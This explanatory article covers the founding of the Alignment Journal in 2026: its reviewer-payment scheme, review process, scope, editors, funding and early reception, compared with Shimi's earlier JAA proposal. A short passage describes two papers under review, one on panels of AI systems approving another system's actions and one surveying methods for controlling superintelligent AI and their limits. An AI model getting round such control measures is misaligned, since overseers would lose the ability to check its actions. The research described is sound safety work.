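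He had been considering a well-funded journal that would pay for careful reviews. Its editors would reject unsuitable papers within about a week, without sending them to reviewers, and the other papers would get their first reviews in about two weeks. Reviewers would fill in structured forms and rank papers by quality and significance, but authors could submit a Google Doc. In his "dream version", prediction markets would forecast each paper's eventual impact, and reviews by successful forecasters would be given more weight.

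Payment and deadlines would address the lack of time and motivation raised in 2021, but they would not create more people able to judge a given paper. One commenter preferred paying for reviews on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, because a separate journal would divide researchers' attention. Farquhar sympathised but thought making something new "wouldn't be that hard". Another commenter had spoken to several people with ideas for a journal or conference, but none of these had happened, mostly because the people were busy with other work.

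## What became of the idea?

Nobody built JAA. In early 2026, Jess Riedel, a senior research scientist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of the Australian research agency CSIRO, announced a separate project, the Alignment Journal. Like Shimi, they thought that alignment research was scattered and that work on forums seldom got deep expert review. But they don't mention Shimi or his essay in their announcement or in the fuller plans they published in April in *An Alignment Journal*, and they could easily have reached the same conclusions independently. They do mention one forerunner, ILIAD, an organisation that supports mathematical work on alignment and runs a conference series of the same name.

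### A trial run at ODYSSEY

The organisers tried out two ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series. They paid reviewers, offering $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. For another $100, they asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a reviewer abstract, a short public account of the paper's content, strengths and weaknesses. Papers had 2.5 reviews on average, at about $300 each, so reviewing an accepted paper cost roughly $850 including the abstract. If every reviewer earned at least $200, an average of $300 means that about half of the reviews were rated excellent.

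The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. The organisers wondered whether payment should depend on the whole exchange, though they could not separate the effects of the money and the conference deadline. When they described the trial in April, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the scheme, so the trial is weak evidence that payment improves reviews.

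The trial is more informative about the abstracts. The organisers had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but found very little conflict. The three examples they published are fairly frank, although they chose them to show the value of the format. One concerns a decision theory paper by Abram Demski, who wrote in his own abstract that earlier results had relied on strong assumptions. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that Demski's theorems rely on strong assumptions too, and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. He still recommended that people interested in the theory read the paper carefully. Another reviewer, who chose to stay anonymous, called a result by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. Aaronson is a prominent computer scientist and sits on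 the journal's advisory board.

### Paying reviewers

The founders planned to pay more at the journal itself, roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review and about $3,000 in total for a paper. Under the formula they suggested in April, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 for each page, leaving out appendices. An excellent review doubles this amount. The reviewer also gets $100 for each week before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, two cases work out as follows:

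- A standard review within three weeks earns $100 + (20 × $20) + $100 = $600.
- An excellent review within two weeks, with the abstract, earns 2 × ($100 + 20 × $20) + (2 × $100) + $300 = $1,500.

In the second case, the reviewer gets $500 extra for quality and only $200 for speed. That is sensible if editors can recognise an excellent review, but the founders expected some problems. Reviewers might dispute an editor's judgement or suspect that the payment depends on their verdict, and editors might be generous to friends. People who would have reviewed out of goodwill might also lose that motivation once they are paid. Some of the best-qualified reviewers cannot take the money at all, including most staff of government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The journal would give their fee to a charity of their choice, which the founders admitted is a much weaker incentive. They called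 the scheme an experiment that they might scrap.

They defended the cost by comparing it with the $50,000 to $200,000 needed to produce a typical research paper in the United States, to which $3,000 would add 1.5% to 6%. A journal that handled forty papers a year, the hypothetical figure used earlier for JAA, would spend $120,000 a year on reviews. Since the founders do not intend to charge authors or readers, donors would have to provide this money every year.

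### From submission to publication

Authors must post their paper on a standard preprint server under their own names before submitting it, unless the server does not take that kind of paper. Editors reject unsuitable submissions without review and list the others on the journal's homepage, where researchers can volunteer to review them. An editor checks the volunteers' expertise and looks for someone else if none are suitable. Forum users also choose what to comment on, but a forum has no editor to find a reader for a neglected post. The disadvantage of listing submissions publicly is that anyone can notice when one is never published and infer that the editors rejected it or the authors withdrew it.

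In the April plans, reviewers know who the authors are, but the authors do not learn the reviewers' names during the private discussion. If the editors accept the paper, they normally publish the reviewers' names with the reviewer abstract. If they reject it, the reviewers stay anonymous, although the authors may make the exchange public.

This gives reviewers a reason to be strict, because their names appear only beside accepted papers. A reviewer who passes a friend's weak paper will probably be held responsible for it, which partly solves the problem of politeness that Shimi left to the community's good habits. The risk now, which the founders acknowledged, is that a reviewer could unjustly block a good paper without anyone finding out who did it.

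Authors also have some power over the reviewer abstract. They don't have to endorse it, but they can withdraw the paper, even after acceptance, if they can't get a passage changed. The editor would try hard to find a compromise, and an editor who has already spent weeks on a paper may be tempted to soften the criticism to reach one.

The Alignment Journal is archival, meaning that the published article is the permanent version of record. In April its founders had not decided how to handle extended conference papers. By September they had adopted the policy of the journal JMLR, which accepts a paper that goes well beyond its conference version, for example with new theoretical results, but not one that only adds proofs omitted from that version. Shimi's reply to the worry about careers relied on such extended versions, so it works at the Alignment Journal for authors with enough new material.

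Compulsory preprints provide much of what David wanted from an overlay journal, but they also make a dangerous result public before an editor sees it. The September submission rules do not require a document on information hazards like the one Shimi wanted, which would in any case come too late to keep a result private. The founders had mentioned only an ethics review for "demonstrable, immediate harms".

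### Scope, people and money

A submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The claim could be a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. The editors also want more negative results, including refutations of published work and attempts at formalisation that failed for a clear reason. They reject benchmark papers without review, as well as studies that describe a model's internals without making a formal claim about what such findings can establish, and they are unlikely to consider work on governance for now. *Logical Induction* would fit these rules easily, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* probably would too, so the journal is open to both of Shimi's "hard sells".

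The main criteria for acceptance are correctness, insight and value. A paper has value if it is the most useful thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. This demanding test requires reviewers to judge importance, and Rohin expected them to repeat old disagreements when they did.

Eight senior editors have authority over scholarly decisions: Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy. They usually appoint an action editor to manage each paper's review. Seven advisers give strategic advice and do not normally handle papers, but they may hear complaints against the editors. Besides Aaronson, they are Vince Conitzer; Marcus Hutter; Victoria Krakovna; Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute; Paul Christiano, who originated a widely used method of training AI systems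 on human feedback; and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also given money, and NTT Research, Riedel's employer, contributes in kind. The journal currently belongs to a larger organisation, Principles of Intelligence, but the plan is for it to become an independent nonprofit.

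| | JAA as Shimi proposed it | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' names | Public | Secret during review, normally public after acceptance |
| Reviews | Public in full, beside accepted papers | Private, with a public reviewer abstract |
| Scope | A variety of approaches to alignment | Mainly theory and concepts, with experiments that bear on them |
| Staffing | An editor from each big lab, perhaps some independents, and one person to run the journal | Eight senior editors, two managing editors, a software lead and a head of operations |
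| Money | No plan to pay reviewers; possibly a Long-Term Future Fund grant for the person in charge | Paid reviewers and a year of philanthropic funding |

The two boards differ more than the table shows. Van Roy, who teaches at Stanford and leads a team at Google DeepMind, is the only senior editor the journal lists as working at a large AI company. Having only one such editor should make it easier to find an editor with no stake in a lab's paper, though the founders still had to write a conflict-of-interest policy in April.

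The staff also built a new editorial system, as Shimi had expected his volunteers to do. More than six months passed between the announcement and the opening, so his guess of six months to a year for the software doesn't look too high.

### The opening in October 2026

Soon after the announcement, one of the founders expected to take the first submissions in April at the earliest. In early September the journal began inviting submissions of selected papers, and it planned to open to everyone in October. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit.

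The Alignment Journal's homepage that day listed four papers under review and no published papers. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three, and two of the papers had none. Since reviewers nominally have four weeks and authors then need time to revise, a first publication before December would have been quick. It is not clear whether the journal has published a paper since. The founders want to reduce the time from submission to publication to about a month, but they did not expect to manage this at first.

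Three of the four papers are theoretical. One proves a general condition under which a panel of AI systems can safely approve another system's actions even though no member fully shares the user's goals. Suppose a user wants more of both A and B, and one panel member approves only actions that increase A while another approves only actions that increase B. Any action that both approve is then good for the user. The result also covers panels that act despite a few disapprovals. It does not depend on which models are on the panel, which is the kind of independence the editors ask for.

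The fourth paper surveys methods for controlling superintelligent AI, focusing on their limitations. The journal rejects surveys "without deep synthesis" before review, so the editors presumably thought this one had enough synthesis to be reviewed.

### Readers' objections

After the first announcement, a reader asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy, including work that was unclear even to its author, because many central questions in alignment lacked basic concepts. One of the founders replied that the journal could only review a subject well if it had a good editor for it. Publishing in fields with less objective standards would also be risky for a new technical journal, since seeming even slightly soft could hurt it. The founder conceded that there was no point in a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and suggested that someone compile a list of exemplary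 papers.

The journal has since become more open to philosophy, though probably not to the kind this reader had in mind. Its September scope includes moral philosophy, and Lazar, a senior editor, is a philosopher at Johns Hopkins. He has also started his own venue. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, reported that he is the executive editor of *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, an annual volume with a conference.

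Another reader thought "alignment" was the wrong label because much of the planned scope seemed to be theoretical AI safety, including this reader's own research into which systems are safe for reasons other than having human values. The official scope is still broad. Its stated aim is aligned superintelligence, but it covers the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI systems in general.

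Someone asked about funding from AI labs, which might expect the journal to make evaluations of their models' capabilities more prestigious in return. A founder answered that the risk of bias would outweigh the benefit. Any such arrangement would at least need a disclosure on every paper by the company's employees, and rules to keep editors and reviewers impartial. The founder was more open to personal donations from current or former employees. The September rules make it harder for a lab to exchange funding for prestige in this way, because editors reject capability evaluations without a theoretical or conceptual advance.

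Several readers worried about receiving many poor papers written with AI. One suggested that authors pay a deposit, which they would lose if reviewers rejected the submission as worthless. A founder liked the idea but expected it to alarm the universities and institutes that employ many potential authors. Someone else pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal that readily waives its modest fees and still did not seem overrun. Riedel thought the editors could reject low-quality papers by hand at first, but was unsure how soon they would need automated tools.

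The founders let authors and reviewers use language models freely but hold them responsible for what they submit. The journal might give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, at $30 to $50 a paper. Reviewers would probably receive it after posting their own reports, so that it does not influence their first impressions. Checking four papers by hand is plausible, but an open journal that charges authors nothing could receive many more.

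One critic said the announcement seemed to address LessWrong rather than researchers in general, citing phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact". A founder replied that this was simply how the team talked, and promised more conventional language. The complaint matters because David had warned in 2021 that a separate journal could isolate the field, and a journal trying to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines has to sound welcoming to them.

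The founders acknowledged that the journal could become a "status-chasing bottleneck" or waste researchers' time. They promised to publish figures on turnaround, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the response was positive. A failure could still discourage the next attempt, but other people could at least learn from it.

### Ryan's conditions, five years on

In the comments on *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, Ryan estimated the period in which a journal would become worthwhile. The Alignment Journal arrived about two years after that period ended.

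The first of his four conditions called for at least three times as many safety papers a year as causal inference had in 2021. The journal's founders give no count of alignment papers. The field has visibly grown, and the AAAI conference has since created a special track on AI alignment. That is a sign of demand, but without counts for both fields nobody can say whether the condition has been met.

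The evidence is better on Ryan's second condition, that the editors include three "highly aligned" professors at top-10 schools and three well-cited, "mostly-aligned" ones. Van Roy is a professor at Stanford and Hadfield-Menell an associate professor at MIT. Conitzer is a professor at Carnegie Mellon, also a leading school for computer science, but he is an adviser, not an editor. On a strict count, the first group is one short, even if both editors have tenure and share the field's concerns as strongly as Ryan wanted. Saxe, a professor at University College London, and Lazar are plausible members of the second group. Murfet once held the Australian equivalent of a tenured post but now leads research at Timaeus, an alignment organisation. The journal's biographies do not give citation counts. Even so, the board comes close to the academic standing Ryan wanted.

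The third condition was more than 20 great papers a year with no other top venue, and the founders don't say how many there are. They chose foundational research because people commonly report that conferences serve it badly. Meanwhile, authors have gained other venues, including the AAAI track and, for philosophers, Lazar's new series. The journal's first year of submissions will give a better idea of the number, although some of those who submit could have published elsewhere.

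The last condition was a more than 20% chance of a worse rival journal. Nobody can check such a probability afterwards, though there is some evidence about how likely a rival was. The journal ideas people mentioned in early 2023 had not led to anything by then, but three years later Riedel and MacKinlay announced a journal. Its papers will mostly determine whether it is worse than the one Ryan wanted to wait for, and as of 22 October it had not published any.
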